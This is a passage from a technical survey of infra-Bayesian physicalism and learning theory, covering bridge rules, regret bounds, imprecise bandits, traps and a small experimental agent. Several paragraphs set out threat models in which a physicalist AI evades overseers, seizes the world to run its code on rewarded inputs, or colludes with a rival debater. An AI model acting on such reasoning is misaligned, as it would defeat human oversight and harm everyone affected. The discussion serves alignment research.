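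They thought the most plausible explanation was that humans are not perfect physicalists. Kosoy later sketched a "transcartesian" agent based on this idea. The AI gives itself no special place in the world but treats its user's point of view as privileged. Its loss can then depend on the user's experiences without obeying the monotonicity principle. This design again needs bridge rules, now for the user, and the AI may again come to believe that it is in a simulation. Kosoy argues that this would not create a conflict between the AI and its user, because the user would find the same hypothesis convincing.

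*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) by Marcus Ogren offers the most direct repair. It redefines the theory without the monotonicity requirement, which a review of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* had called by far the biggest issue with the framework.

Changing the monotonicity principle may affect other results that rely on it. Kosoy's proposed interpretation of quantum mechanics fixes the probabilities for each measurable quantity but assumes nothing about how the quantities are correlated. For a monotonic agent, the worst case is then that the universe runs as few computations as possible, and Kosoy expects this case to reproduce the usual quantum predictions. Gergely Szűcs developed the idea in *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which describes the framework as "still somewhat tentative". Anyone adopting a non-monotonic version would need to check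 whether the argument still holds.

### Whether to keep the boundary

In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), Dalrymple considers physicalism philosophically promising and probably necessary for the most ambitious approaches to alignment. But he rejects it for his own proposal, a stop-gap system meant to prevent catastrophe while people work out more of the philosophy.

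He expects physicalist policies to fail conservative safety properties because of "unscoped consequentialism" and "situated awareness". A policy is unscoped if no task, place or deadline limits the results it pursues. A policy with situated awareness reasons about itself as a program running in the world, which could presumably help it evade its overseers. He also thinks a proper physicalist model would probably be harder to compute than one with a boundary and bridge rules. In March 2024 he added a note that his later Safeguarded AI programme had made most of the draft outdated.

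Kosoy's own examples support the worry about scope. Making an AI care mostly about the near future might fail to discourage dangerous long-term plans, because a physicalist agent doesn't care about the time at which a computation runs. It could take over the world first and run its code on the rewarded inputs afterwards. An AI trained to forecast accurately could take over and then run itself on inputs that show it making perfect forecasts. Debate, a method in which two AIs argue against each other and only one can win, fails because the monotonicity principle rules out strictly opposed goals. The two debaters would do better to seize power together and run each other's code on the input "I won the debate". Ogren's repair might make debate work, but removing monotonicity does not by itself help with the other two cases, since the agent's loss still depends on computations wherever and whenever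 they run.

Kosoy concludes that physicalism makes most safety methods more dangerous unless the AI also learns its user's values. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes Physicalist Superimitation as a way to learn them. The AI would use the bridge transform to find the agents that the universe is running and identify its user among them, for example as the person it first exchanged signals with in a closed room. It would then infer the user's goals from the user's program as it was before the AI began to influence the user, so that the AI gains nothing by changing the user. Kosoy thinks this is the only method with a convincing account of how to keep malign hypotheses from taking over an AI.

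That account depends on a conjecture that two physicalist agents in the same universe will reach similar beliefs if they start with similar priors and share most of their evidence. Suppose simulators want to deceive Alice, who is watching Bob closely. They have to simulate Bob as well, so Bob should take the possibility of a simulation as seriously as Alice does. An AI and its user would then agree about how likely they are to be in a simulation. Nobody has proved the conjecture, and the method is still informal.

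It is also unclear how much computation the bridge transform requires. With ten yes-or-no programs there are 1,024 computational universes and 2¹⁰²⁴ sets of them, a number with 309 digits, so a program that applied the transform's definition directly would never finish in practice. Faster methods may exist for structured hypotheses, but Kosoy and Appel left the transform's complexity an open question.

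For a model that people write and review, Dalrymple's choice looks right. Reviewers can inspect bridge rules one at a time, and the towel and simulator problems arise mainly when an agent searches a vast space of hypotheses on its own. A model with a boundary can still include the machine's cameras, cables and data centre as ordinary physical objects, and Dalrymple expects checks against the whole model to rule out policies that tamper with the sensors. Kosoy told Filan that initial work on predictors and self-modification does not need physicalism.

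Physicalism may still matter for the AI systems that help write the model, because those systems could be learning from very broad priors. Kosoy suspects that some Cartesian agents with access to a computer could discover physicalism by running short versions of their own code. Developers would then need the theory to understand what the agents believed, even if the developers had never meant to build a physicalist agent.

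## What such an agent can be proved to learn

An agent that keeps a boundary between itself and the world has to learn about the world by acting in it. Its designers want a proof that it will eventually act well whichever of its hypotheses is true, and they want to know what happens if none of them is completely true. David Matolcsi's *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023) compares what can be proved about this in each of the two theories.

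### Learnable classes of hypotheses

Suppose the agent suffers a bounded loss on every turn, written ℓ₀, ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on. Its overall loss is the weighted average

(1 − γ)(ℓ₀ + γℓ₁ + γ²ℓ₂ + ...),

where the discount γ is slightly less than 1. The number 1/(1 − γ) works like a lifespan, so an agent with γ = 0.999 cares about roughly the next 1,000 turns. The agent's regret in an environment is its expected overall loss minus that of the best policy for that environment. A class of environments is learnable if some family of policies, one for each γ, has a regret that tends to zero in every environment in the class as γ approaches 1. A longer life makes learning cheaper, since a thousand turns of experiments hardly affect an average over a million.

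The simplest learnable environments are bandits, in which each observation depends only on the latest action. The agent can learn a bandit by usually taking the action with the lowest average loss so far and trying the others less and less often, without ever stopping. A wider learnable class consists of environments with finitely many hidden states in which the agent can always get from any state to any other.

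In infra-Bayesian learning, where a hypothesis may be a set of environments, a policy's regret is its worst-case loss over the set minus the lowest worst-case loss any policy could achieve. The definition of learnability is otherwise the same. If the true environment satisfies a learnable hypothesis, the agent's average loss therefore falls to the level the hypothesis guarantees, or lower. When several hypotheses are true, the agent does about as well as the best of their guarantees, or better.

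The rule for ordinary bandits also works for bandits whose actions have credal sets. Suppose that action *a* has an expected loss of at most *c* under every distribution in its set. The agent keeps trying *a*, so its record for *a* settles at *c* or below, and it plays another action most of the time only while that action's record is at least as good. Murphy (the imaginary adversary who picks the worst case) can make a bad action look good for a while, but that action's record worsens once Murphy stops, and the agent switches. Kosoy has proved a similar result for partial hypotheses with finitely many hidden states, provided the agent can get from any state to any other no matter what Murphy does.

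### Bayesian learners outside their hypothesis class

An agent can learn a broad class of environments and still not behave sensibly outside it. Matolcsi shows this with an agent that has two actions: X, which incurs no loss, and Y, which incurs a loss of 1. Its actions don't affect the observations, so it should always play X. Its policy, however, is to play Y as long as the observations run 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and to switch permanently to X at the first exception.

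If the hypotheses are all bandits, this policy learns the class. It plays Y twice on average when the observations are fair coin flips, and at most 2.2 times on average under any bandit. But if the observations actually alternate, it plays Y forever. A little noise does not necessarily prevent this, because a similar policy can tolerate occasional exceptions to the pattern and still have low regret under every bandit.

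Adding hypotheses with hidden states fixes this failure, since two states can produce an alternating sequence. But the same problem arises with a more complicated sequence, in which the observation is 1 on every turn whose number is square-free (not divisible by 4, 9, 25 or any other square above 1) and 0 otherwise. Every hypothesis with finitely many states gives long stretches of this sequence a vanishing probability, so a policy can play Y throughout it and still have low regret on the whole class. The sequence has a short description, so a real environment could plausibly produce it.

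These policies are odd, and Matolcsi admits finding the counterexample contrived. A Bayes-optimal policy, which minimises expected loss under a prior, avoids some of these failures. If the prior contains only environments that the agent's actions don't affect, and at least one of them gives every finite sequence a nonzero probability, the policy never plays an action that is worse than another no matter what the agent observes.

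The protection disappears once the prior includes environments that respond to the agent. Suppose each observation of 1 now lowers the agent's reward by 10, and the observations spell out a message in Morse code. The message says that if the agent plays Y until turn 1,000, it will then see 1,000 turns of 0s. The agent does so, but the 0s don't follow, and a new message says the same about turn 10,000. Under a suitable prior, the latest message is true in most of the hypotheses that predict Morse code, so the agent believes each message in turn.

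At turn *t*, the agent accepts a loss of 1 for at least an even chance of saving 10 at turn 10*t*. This trade looks worthwhile as long as 5γ⁹ᵗ > 1, which holds until about turn 0.18/(1 − γ), or 18% of the agent's lifespan. A longer life doesn't reduce this share, so the agent's regret stays at about 0.16 per turn. The class is learnable because actions have only temporary consequences under each of its hypotheses. The agent fails because the lying environment is not in the class.

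### Whether Solomonoff induction predicts the even bits

The Morse-code example needs a peculiar prior. A more natural one is Solomonoff's simplicity prior, which AIXI uses. Kosoy's test case for it is an infinite string whose even-numbered bits are all 0. If no program can produce the odd-numbered bits, the whole string lies outside the prior, even though the rule for the even-numbered bits is easy to spot.

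Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved in 2011 that normalised Solomonoff induction learns the rule. The probability it assigns to a 0 at the next even position tends to 1, whatever the odd bits are. Matolcsi conjectured that it also succeeds when each even bit is independently 0 with probability 80%, but the question was still open in 2023. It was also unclear whether an agent that chooses actions using this kind of prior would learn to play X in every world that its actions don't affect.

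Proving that an infra-Bayesian agent learns either rule about the even bits does not require a difficult theorem, because the agent can hold each rule as a hypothesis in its own right.

### What the infra-Bayesian guarantee still permits

An infra-Bayesian agent whose hypotheses are all bandits can still do badly on the alternating sequence. Suppose again that each 1 adds 10 to the agent's loss and each Y adds 1, and that each hypothesis gives a range for the probability of a 1. If the range tops out at 99% or less, an alternating run soon ends, so playing Y during the run adds little loss. If the range goes higher, Murphy can show 1s almost all the time, for a loss of at least 9.9 a turn. Alternating and tricking the agent into playing Y would give a loss of only 5 + 1 = 6 a turn. Murphy would therefore never choose to alternate, so the flaw in the agent's policy does not raise its worst-case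 loss.

Partial hypotheses do better on the square-free sequence. About 60.8% of numbers are square-free, so an agent that always plays Y loses about 6.08 + 1 = 7.08 a turn on average. Whether a hypothesis rules out this flaw depends on how much damage Murphy could do without exploiting the flaw.

| What the hypothesis fixes | Murphy's best loss per turn if the agent plays X | Loss on the square-free sequence with Y | Flaw raises the worst case? |
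|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 7.08 | no |
| Every fourth bit is 0 | 7.5 | 7.08 | no |
| Every fourth and every ninth bit is 0 | 6.67 | 7.08 | yes |

Under the hypothesis in the bottom row, the flawed policy has a regret of about 0.41 per turn, so an agent that learns this hypothesis cannot have the flaw. The agent doesn't need the exact rule for square-free numbers, but it does need a description that accounts for most of the good observations. The hope for infra-Bayesian learning is that a hypothesis class small enough for an agent to use will describe every likely environment this closely, but nobody has shown what such a class would contain.

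The problem arises when the world turns out better than a hypothesis guarantees. If a hypothesis guarantees a loss of at most 7 per turn and the world causes only 5, the agent can waste 2 each turn and still meet its guarantee. Matolcsi illustrates this with an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns its hand and assumes the worst about everything else. While things go badly, it avoids the stove. Then the rain stops and the agent finds a coin in its pocket. None of its hypotheses explains so much good luck, so it can touch the stove without violating any guarantee.

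One proposed remedy is to add hypotheses of the form "the stove burns, and everything else causes an average loss of at most *c*", for many values of *c*. But it is hard to choose the period for the average. If the period is fixed, ever longer runs of good and bad luck will eventually falsify the hypothesis. Averaging over the agent's whole life would mean writing its discount into the hypothesis, which can make the class of hypotheses unlearnable. For example, if a stove might turn things to gold after burning the agent for half its life, the agent could find out only by being burned for that long.

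Kosoy replied that the agent might touch the stove because it is exploring, just as early chemists experimented with substances that looked useless. A natural learning algorithm follows a plan only if some plausible hypothesis recommends it, so it would not return to the stove just because the weather was good. Matolcsi answered that this agent has already been burned many times, and that it is strange for the weather to remove the guarantee. Kosoy agreed that low regret does not rule out the behaviour and tried to find a stronger requirement that would. One candidate required policies to remain optimal when a little noise is added to the hypothesis. Kosoy withdrew the original form of this proposal because a vague hypothesis and a more detailed one can both be true and have different optimal policies.

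Kosoy is probably right about how natural algorithms behave, but a safety proof needs a property that follows from the theorem. At present, a regret bound can show that an agent will do at least as well as its hypotheses guarantee, but not that it will avoid a particular foolish action.

Matolcsi concluded that the current guarantees for infra-Bayesian agents are "pretty weak", though the theory may be getting closer to answering the question. In a less technical companion review, written after three and a half months of study, Matolcsi was harsher, finding many definitions and conjectures but very few proved properties that AIXI lacks. Matolcsi also doubted that real AI systems would resemble any ideal agent closely enough for the theory to help, and advised new researchers to try their own approach first. Kosoy replied that in repeated games with predictors, an infra-Bayesian learner provably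 reaches the optimal reward if the game is pseudocausal, while a classical learner can fail. But Kosoy acknowledged that this described a goal for learning algorithms and did not supply a particular algorithm.

### Regret bounds for imprecise bandits

Much of the progress since Matolcsi's review has been in regret bounds, which limit how large the regret can be after a given number of rounds, whereas learnability only requires the regret to vanish eventually.

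The classical benchmark is the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm for bandits with rewards between −1 and 1. In each round, it adds a bonus of 2√(ln *N* / *t*) to each arm's average reward and plays the arm with the highest total. Here *N* is the number of rounds and *t* is the number of times the agent has tried the arm. The agent either does well because the arm is as good as this optimistic estimate, or learns more about the arm and shrinks its bonus. With *K* arms, total regret is at most 8√(*KN* ln *N*) + 3*K*. For ten arms and a million rounds, this bound is about 94,000, or 0.094 a round. No algorithm can improve much on this rate in general, because every policy has regret of at least √(*KN*)/10 on some bandit.

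Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, gave each arm a fixed but unknown credal set of outcomes. On each round, the agent picks an arm and an adversary picks any distribution from that arm's set. Regret is the shortfall from the best lower expectation that any arm offers. Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB, adapts the optimistic principle of UCB to this game. Its main theorem covers hypotheses that put linear equations on the probabilities, such as "outcomes 2 and 3 are equally likely". Up to logarithmic factors, regret over *T* rounds is at most proportional to

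*Z*²(1/*s* + 1)*R*√(*WT*).

Here *Z* is the number of dimensions in which the hypotheses vary, and *W* is the dimension of the space in which the equations take their values. *R* measures how sensitive the equations are to small errors. The number *s* is the sine of an angle between the credal set and the boundary of the space of all distributions, so the bound gets worse when the two meet at a shallow angle. The bound doesn't depend on the number of arms or outcomes. Regret per round falls like 1/√*T*, as it does for UCB.

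### The decision-estimation coefficient

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends the theory from bandits with linear hypotheses to a general class of repeated decisions. One of its examples is a household robot that can predict how objects move but knows only a set of distributions for how people behave. The environment can respond to everything the agent has done, as long as it stays within the set that the true hypothesis allows.

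The theory centres on the decision-estimation coefficient, which Foster and colleagues introduced for ordinary hypotheses. It measures how well an agent can balance earning rewards against gathering information in a single round. The agent starts from an estimate of what each action will produce. Some hypotheses are close to that estimate on the actions the agent is likely to take, so the agent will learn little from the round about whether they are true. It should therefore choose its action probabilities to minimize the shortfall from those hypotheses' guarantees. The coefficient is the shortfall that remains for the worst possible estimate.

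Appel and Kosoy had to change what "close" means. They measure the distance from the estimate to the nearest distribution in a hypothesis's set, so the distance is zero if the estimate is in the set. They also give distant hypotheses partial weight instead of ignoring them. If the average squared distance allowed is ε², a hypothesis at twice that squared distance can have half weight.

For example, an agent might face a machine with two levers. The safe lever always pays 50 cents, and the risky lever pays either $1 or nothing. Under the generous hypothesis, the risky lever's chance of paying is always at least 70%, so an agent that plays it is guaranteed at least 70 cents a round on average. Under the open hypothesis, that chance could be anything, so the best guarantee is the 50 cents from the safe lever.

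Suppose the agent currently estimates a 40% chance for the risky lever and plays it with probability *p*. It expects to earn 0.5 − 0.1*p* dollars, which is 0.1*p* short of the open guarantee and 0.2 + 0.1*p* short of the generous one. The open hypothesis is at distance zero. The squared Hellinger distance (a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are) between chances of 40% and 70% is 0.047. The agent can detect this difference only when it plays the risky lever, so the generous hypothesis has a weight of at most ε²/(0.047*p*). The combined shortfall is

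0.1*p* + 0.2 × ε²/(0.047*p*).

For ε = 0.01, this has a minimum of about 1.3 cents at *p* ≈ 6.5%. Playing the risky lever more often would cost too much if the estimate is right, and playing it less often would leave the generous hypothesis untested. Repeating the calculation for other estimates gives a coefficient of about 1.4ε when ε is small.

The agent also needs a source of estimates. Appel and Kosoy use a kind of prediction market in which each hypothesis is a bettor. The market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the odds kept contradicting a true hypothesis, its bettor would eventually own more than the total wealth. That is impossible, so the total error must be small.

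With a credal set, an estimate can also be consistent with a hypothesis and still overstate the reward. For example, the risky lever may pay 80% of the time while the agent keeps estimating 90%, which the generous hypothesis allows. An extra, pessimistic bettor corrects this by profiting whenever the market's estimate of the reward is too high.

With two levers and a million rounds, the theorem limits regret to about 15,400 dollars, or 1.5 cents a round. If the risky lever's chance of paying out never falls below 70%, the agent's expected average is at least 68 cents a round. Otherwise it is at least 48 cents, even if the machine changes its odds in response to the agent's choices.

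The coefficient also largely determines which problems are learnable at a useful rate. Leaving aside the cost of estimation, the bounds are as follows.

| How the coefficient shrinks | Regret is at most about | Regret is at least about |
|---|---|---|
| ε | *T*^(1/2) | no bound from this theorem |
| ε^(1/2) | *T*^(3/4) | *T*^(1/2) |
| ε^(1/3) | *T*^(5/6) | *T*^(3/4) |

If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can keep regret below *T*<sup>*c*</sup> for any fixed *c* < 1.

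For linear hypotheses, Appel and Kosoy reduce the factor *Z*² in the 2024 bound to *Z*. They also study robust Markov decision processes, in which each move between states has a credal set. With *S* states, *A* actions and *T* episodes of *H* steps, their regret bound is roughly *H*√(*S*³*AT*), whereas the best earlier bound grew like *T*^(2/3). The new bound is smaller only after about *S*⁷*A* episodes, or 40 million for ten states and four actions, ignoring constants, logarithms and a difference in how the two results scale rewards.

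### The price of vague hypotheses

A vague hypothesis can also be harder to identify than an exact one. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies this in a setting without probabilities or actions. Each hypothesis gives a set of possible labels for each case. For a car, these could be all the positions that its engine and brakes would let the driver reach in the next second. The learner also predicts a set, and its prediction is correct if the set contains the label that occurs and no label that the true hypothesis excludes.

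With ordinary hypotheses, a learner that knows one of 1,000 is true can keep its mistakes below ten, because each mistake can eliminate half of those that remain. Now suppose there are 1,000 cases and 1,000 hypotheses, and each hypothesis requires the label 1 in a different case and allows 0 or 1 in every other. If the learner predicts only 1 in some case, it may see a 0, which eliminates just one hypothesis. If it allows both labels, its prediction may be too vague, and neither label would reveal the mistake. An adversary can therefore force 999 mistakes.

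In general, the number of mistakes over *N* rounds either stays bounded, grows roughly like √*N* or grows in proportion to *N*, depending on the hypothesis class. Kosoy assumes throughout that one of the hypotheses is true. A modeller who makes hypotheses vaguer so that one of them is more likely to be true may therefore slow the agent's learning.

### Irreversible mistakes

None of these results covers traps, which are actions with permanent consequences. In Matolcsi's example, the agent is in one of two environments. In the first, moving left on the first turn leads to the lowest possible loss forever and moving right leads to the highest. In the second, the results are reversed. If losses run from 0 to 1, every policy has a regret of at least 1/2 in at least one of the environments, and tossing a coin gives a regret of 1/2 in both. A longer lifetime doesn't reduce this regret, because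 the agent cannot undo its first move.

Using sets of environments does not solve this problem. If the modeller merges the two environments into one Knightian hypothesis, any fixed first move has a worst-case loss of 1, and choosing the move by coin toss lowers this only to 1/2. The agent that tosses a coin has zero regret, but only because no policy can guarantee better than an even chance of the worst outcome under this hypothesis.

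The regret theorems avoid traps by assumption. In a bandit, each action has the same credal set on every round, and in an episodic process each episode starts afresh. The guarantee still doesn't count permanent damage to payoffs above the level it guarantees. Suppose the risky lever would pay 90% of the time until the agent first played the safe one, and 70% from then on. A single safe play would cost the agent 20 cents on average on every later risky play, but its regret under the generous hypothesis would stay within the bound.

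In a review, Matolcsi called traps the most serious shortcoming of AIXI as a realistic model of an agent, and reported that Kosoy's plans for handling them were still unexplored ideas. Aryal and colleagues have tested a small infra-Bayesian agent on a simulated bandit with a trap, but simulating one case doesn't prove a general result. Where a mistake could be permanent, developers need to know about the danger before the agent acts, which is a reason to build a world model in advance rather than rely on trial and error.

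### Rich hypotheses and efficient computation

The error of the prediction market grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, which makes the regret bounds look encouraging for large classes. Going from two hypotheses to 2¹⁰⁰, one for every string of 100 bits, would roughly triple the part of the regret bound that depends on this error, if the coefficient stayed the same. But the algorithm would then have to update about 10³⁰ bettors on every round, one for each hypothesis. Appel and Kosoy do not claim that their methods are computationally efficient, and they leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret proportional to √*T* for robust decision processes when the agent cannot see which distribution the adversary chose.

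Matolcsi doubted that theory could identify a class of hypotheses both detailed enough to give good guarantees and small enough for a realistic agent. Kosoy replied that a prior that is both rich and tractable probably exists. A version of Solomonoff's prior with limits on computation almost works, and fails only because certain problems are too hard to solve efficiently. The success of deep learning also suggests that simple algorithms can learn about many subjects, and Kosoy expects a mathematical explanation for this that involves such a prior.

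In papers from 2026, Kosoy looks for such classes in a simpler setting, the prediction of sequences that follow an exact rule. The aim is an algorithm that runs quickly, has a proved limit on its mistakes and eventually predicts a rich variety of sequences almost perfectly. Neither Solomonoff induction, which is uncomputable, nor deep learning, which lacks strong proved limits on mistakes, meets this aim. *Stringological sequence prediction I* (Kosoy, 2026) measures a sequence's complexity by the size of a simple machine or program that can produce it, and gives time- and space-efficient algorithms whose number of mistakes depends on that size.

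One such machine reads the digits of a position and outputs the symbol there. Five states are enough to produce the sequence of the coin with doubling runs, which Laplace's rule never learns. *Stringological sequence prediction II* (Kosoy, 2026) gives an algorithm for predicting the sequences of machines that read the digits from right to left. If the machine has *m* states and reads base-*k* digits, the number of mistakes the algorithm makes over *n* symbols is at most proportional to *km* log(*km*) log *n*. For a fixed machine, squaring the sequence length therefore only doubles this bound.

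The same paper gives a polynomial-time algorithm for a broader measure of complexity, which counts the equations needed to specify a sequence by fixing single symbols and matching evenly spaced subsequences. But Kosoy found no useful limit on the memory this algorithm needs. *Stringological sequence prediction III* (Kosoy, 2026) covers only sequences that a certain kind of program can build by interleaving shorter ones in layers. For highly structured sequences of this kind, the running time is nearly proportional to the sequence's length, and the memory grows only as a power of the length's logarithm. It is not known whether a more efficient algorithm must cover fewer sequences. These algorithms only predict, and each assumes an exact rule for the whole sequence, so their efficiency has yet to be combined with partial hypotheses and actions.

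## A small working agent and the charge of excessive caution

In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues published the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. It handles only problems with finitely many outcomes in which the agent's actions don't change the situation it faces next. The experiments are small enough to check by hand, and they measure how much the theory's pessimism hurts the agent's performance, which critics had mostly discussed in the abstract.

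### How the program stores and uses its beliefs

The program stores an infradistribution as a finite list of a-measures, the corners of its set of minimal points. For a bandit, each a-measure holds a weighted list of possible reward probabilities for each arm. The history is just two counts per arm, the number of pulls *N* and the number of rewards *R*, and a candidate probability *p* gives such a history the probability

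*p*^*R* (1 − *p*)^(*N* − *R*).

Suppose the candidates 0.3 and 0.7 start with equal weight and an arm pays on three of its first five pulls. The formula gives 0.013 and 0.031, so the weights become 30% and 70%, and the chance of a reward on the next pull is 0.58.

In each round the program goes through three steps:

1. It calculates the lower expectation of every policy on a fixed grid, which includes policies that choose at random.
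2. It takes the policy with the highest lower expectation, draws an action from it, and passes both the policy and the action to the environment, so that a simulated predictor can respond to the policy.
3. It updates every a-measure on the list by the infra-Bayesian rule and renormalises the set.

New evidence never lengthens the list, because the update creates no new corners, but combining hypotheses can lengthen it. A Knightian union of ten hypotheses with two corners each needs at most 20 a-measures. A weighted mixture of the same hypotheses can need 2¹⁰, or 1,024, because it takes one member from each hypothesis. The program works only with small hypothesis spaces, and Aryal and colleagues leave larger ones to future work.

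### A bandit with nothing to learn

With only one a-measure on the list, there is no worst case to find, so the program should behave exactly like a Bayesian. Aryal and colleagues checked this on four two-armed bandits, giving both agents the same grid of hypotheses, a uniform prior and the same random seeds. The agents' choices and regret matched exactly. This was a useful test of the code more than of the theory.

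The next bandit has Knightian uncertainty. The first arm pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Something unknown, possibly an adversary, picks both probabilities afresh each round. The lower expectations are 0.3 and 0.4, so the agent always pulls the second arm. It would keep doing so even if the first arm had paid better for a thousand rounds, since an adversary could be using those rewards to lure it into switching.

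The table gives the regret at the corners of the allowed range, measured against the better arm.

| True probabilities (first arm, second arm) | Regret per round from the first arm | Regret per round from the second arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.3, 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.7, 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.7, 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 |

The infra-Bayesian agent can lose at most 0.3 a round, while an agent that always pulls the first arm can lose 0.5. But the Bayesian agents in this experiment were each certain of one corner, and only the one certain of 0.7 and 0.4 would pull the first arm. A Bayesian with a uniform prior expects 0.5 from the first arm and 0.6 from the second, so it makes the same choice as the infra-Bayesian agent, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment shows that a badly chosen prior can increase an agent's losses, which Bayesians already accept.

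A stronger comparison would be a Bayesian agent that adopts the worst-case prior. Buening et al. found in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* that policies based on such priors were more robust than policies that assumed a uniform prior. Here, one worst-case prior assigns certainty to the values 0.3 and 0.4, and an agent using it would also choose the second arm.

The agent's possible regret stays at 0.3 a round, so the total grows in proportion to the number of rounds. This growth is partly due to the benchmark, and not only to a failure to learn. Kosoy measures regret in imprecise bandits against the best available guarantee, which here is 0.4 a round, and by that standard the agent has no regret.

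### Newcomb's problem with an unreliable predictor

In the program's version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1, and the opaque box holds $10 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box. The agent chooses a probability *p* of taking one box. A predictor with accuracy α, between 0.5 and 1, reads this policy and predicts one-boxing with probability

(2α − 1)*p* + (1 − α).

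If α is 1, this is simply *p*. If α is 0.5, it is one half whatever the agent does. The agent receives $10 whenever the predictor expects one-boxing, plus $1 whenever it takes both boxes, so its expected reward is

10[(2α − 1)*p* + 1 − α] + (1 − *p*) = 11 − 10α + (20α − 11)*p*.

The reward rises with *p* when 20α is greater than 11, so the agent should always take one box if the accuracy is above 0.55 and always take both if it is below. At exactly 0.55, every policy earns $5.50. At 0.9, one-boxing earns $9 and two-boxing earns $2. With the traditional prizes of $1,000 and $1 million, the threshold would be 0.5005.

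The program followed this rule in simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes. It also found the best policies in several related games with predictors, some of which require the agent to randomise. But it had nothing to learn, because Aryal and colleagues gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and its beliefs never change. The derivation above also uses an ordinary expected value rather than a worst case, so any agent that compares whole policies by expected reward would switch at the same point. The experiment does confirm that the program can handle an environment that depends on the agent's policy.

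### The price of avoiding a trap

The last experiment is the most informative, because the infra-Bayesian agent both learns something and loses reward by being cautious. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. These are the only rewards in a safe world, but in a risky world the better arm is also a trap that occasionally gives −1,000.

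The Bayesian agents have a prior probability that the world is risky. Some choose greedily, taking the arm with the highest expected reward. Others use Thompson sampling, drawing a hypothesis at random according to its current weight and acting as if it were true. The infra-Bayesian agent has ordinary probabilities for which arm is better but forms a Knightian union of the safe and risky worlds.

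| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior for risky | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
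| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The regret figures fit runs of 100 rounds in which each pull of the trapped arm has a 1% chance of catastrophe. Such a pull yields 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 on average, 9.6 less than the other arm. The median infra-Bayesian run in the risky setting therefore contains one pull of the trapped arm. A Bayesian who thinks the world is almost certainly safe keeps pulling that arm until a catastrophe shows that it isn't safe. The chance of at least one catastrophe in 100 pulls is 63%, close to the rates in the table.

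In the mostly safe setting, the infra-Bayesian agent learns which arm gives the higher reward and then avoids it, because any trap would be on that arm. The agent therefore loses 0.4 in reward each round, and it never learns whether there is a trap, since it could find out only by pulling the arm it avoids.

The value of this caution depends on how common risky worlds are. The greedy Bayesian loses around 600 in each risky world, which adds about 6 to its average regret per run if 1% of worlds are risky. The infra-Bayesian agent avoids this but loses about 40 in nearly every run, so its average regret is lower only if more than roughly 6% of worlds are risky. A developer who has no idea how common risky worlds are may still prefer the cautious agent, since it never does as badly as a Bayesian with the wrong prior.

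### Whether pessimism can be confined

The trap bandit lends some support to a complaint critics made from the start, that infra-Bayesian agents are too cautious. One commenter on the founding post pointed out that, in the worst case, a person could have a stroke in the next few seconds, yet nobody chooses policies by how well they handle that. Matolcsi, asked later whether an infra-Bayesian agent would do worse than a Bayesian one in ordinary conditions, agreed that the infra-Bayesian agent was probably "unnecessarily paranoid".

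Kosoy replied to the commenter that the agent has a prior over many hypotheses and applies the worst case only within each one. One hypothesis can cap the chance of a stroke, and the agent can learn that it holds and plan accordingly. On this view, the agent assumes the worst only about what is "not only unknown but unknowable".

The trap bandit partly supports this reply. Suppose the modeller can justify an upper limit of 2% on the chance of a risky world. Once the agent knows which arm pays better, the worst expected reward from that arm is 0.7 − 0.02 × 10 = 0.5. The other arm gives 0.3, so the maximin agent takes the better arm, as it would for any upper limit below 4%. The agent in the experiment was so cautious because its designers had told it nothing about the risk. But an agent can discover whether a trap exists, though doing so may lose it a lot of reward, so whether pessimism stays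 within Kosoy's limits depends on how the modeller divides the unknowns between weights and unions.

In the bandit with ranges, the agent cannot learn anything under its one hypothesis, but it could with a richer prior. Suppose the modeller gives 5% weight to the hypothesis that the first arm always gives a reward at least 60% of the time, and leaves 95% on the original ranges. A hundred test pulls of the first arm lower the original guarantee by at most about 10 rewards. If the new hypothesis is true, moving to the first arm raises the guarantee by 0.2 per round. With those weights, the test is worthwhile if the agent has at least about 1,000 rounds left. The agent would try the first arm and return to the second if the results were poor.

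The program by Aryal and colleagues cannot plan such a test, because it chooses greedily. They list multi-step decisions as future work. Their experiments therefore show how pessimism hurts the performance of an agent that doesn't plan ahead, and Kosoy's claim about learning agents still depends on the regret theorems for support.

The same commenter also pointed out, correctly, that if the truth may lie outside all the agent's hypotheses, the worst case among them is not the real worst case either. Partial hypotheses are easier to satisfy than complete ones, but the guarantee still fails if they are all false.

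Another commenter asked why the agent should plan for the worst case rather than the best, since much of the mathematics would work equally well for both. Kosoy's reason is that only worst-case planning gives a lower bound on how well a learning agent will eventually perform.

Choosing a set of distributions can look arbitrary, as can choosing a single one. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, criticises the "incredible certitude" of exact policy predictions that rest on unsupported assumptions, and argues for reporting the range of outcomes that the data and credible assumptions allow. This is a good argument for using ranges, but it doesn't establish that one should judge each option by the worst outcome in its range.

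### Minimax regret

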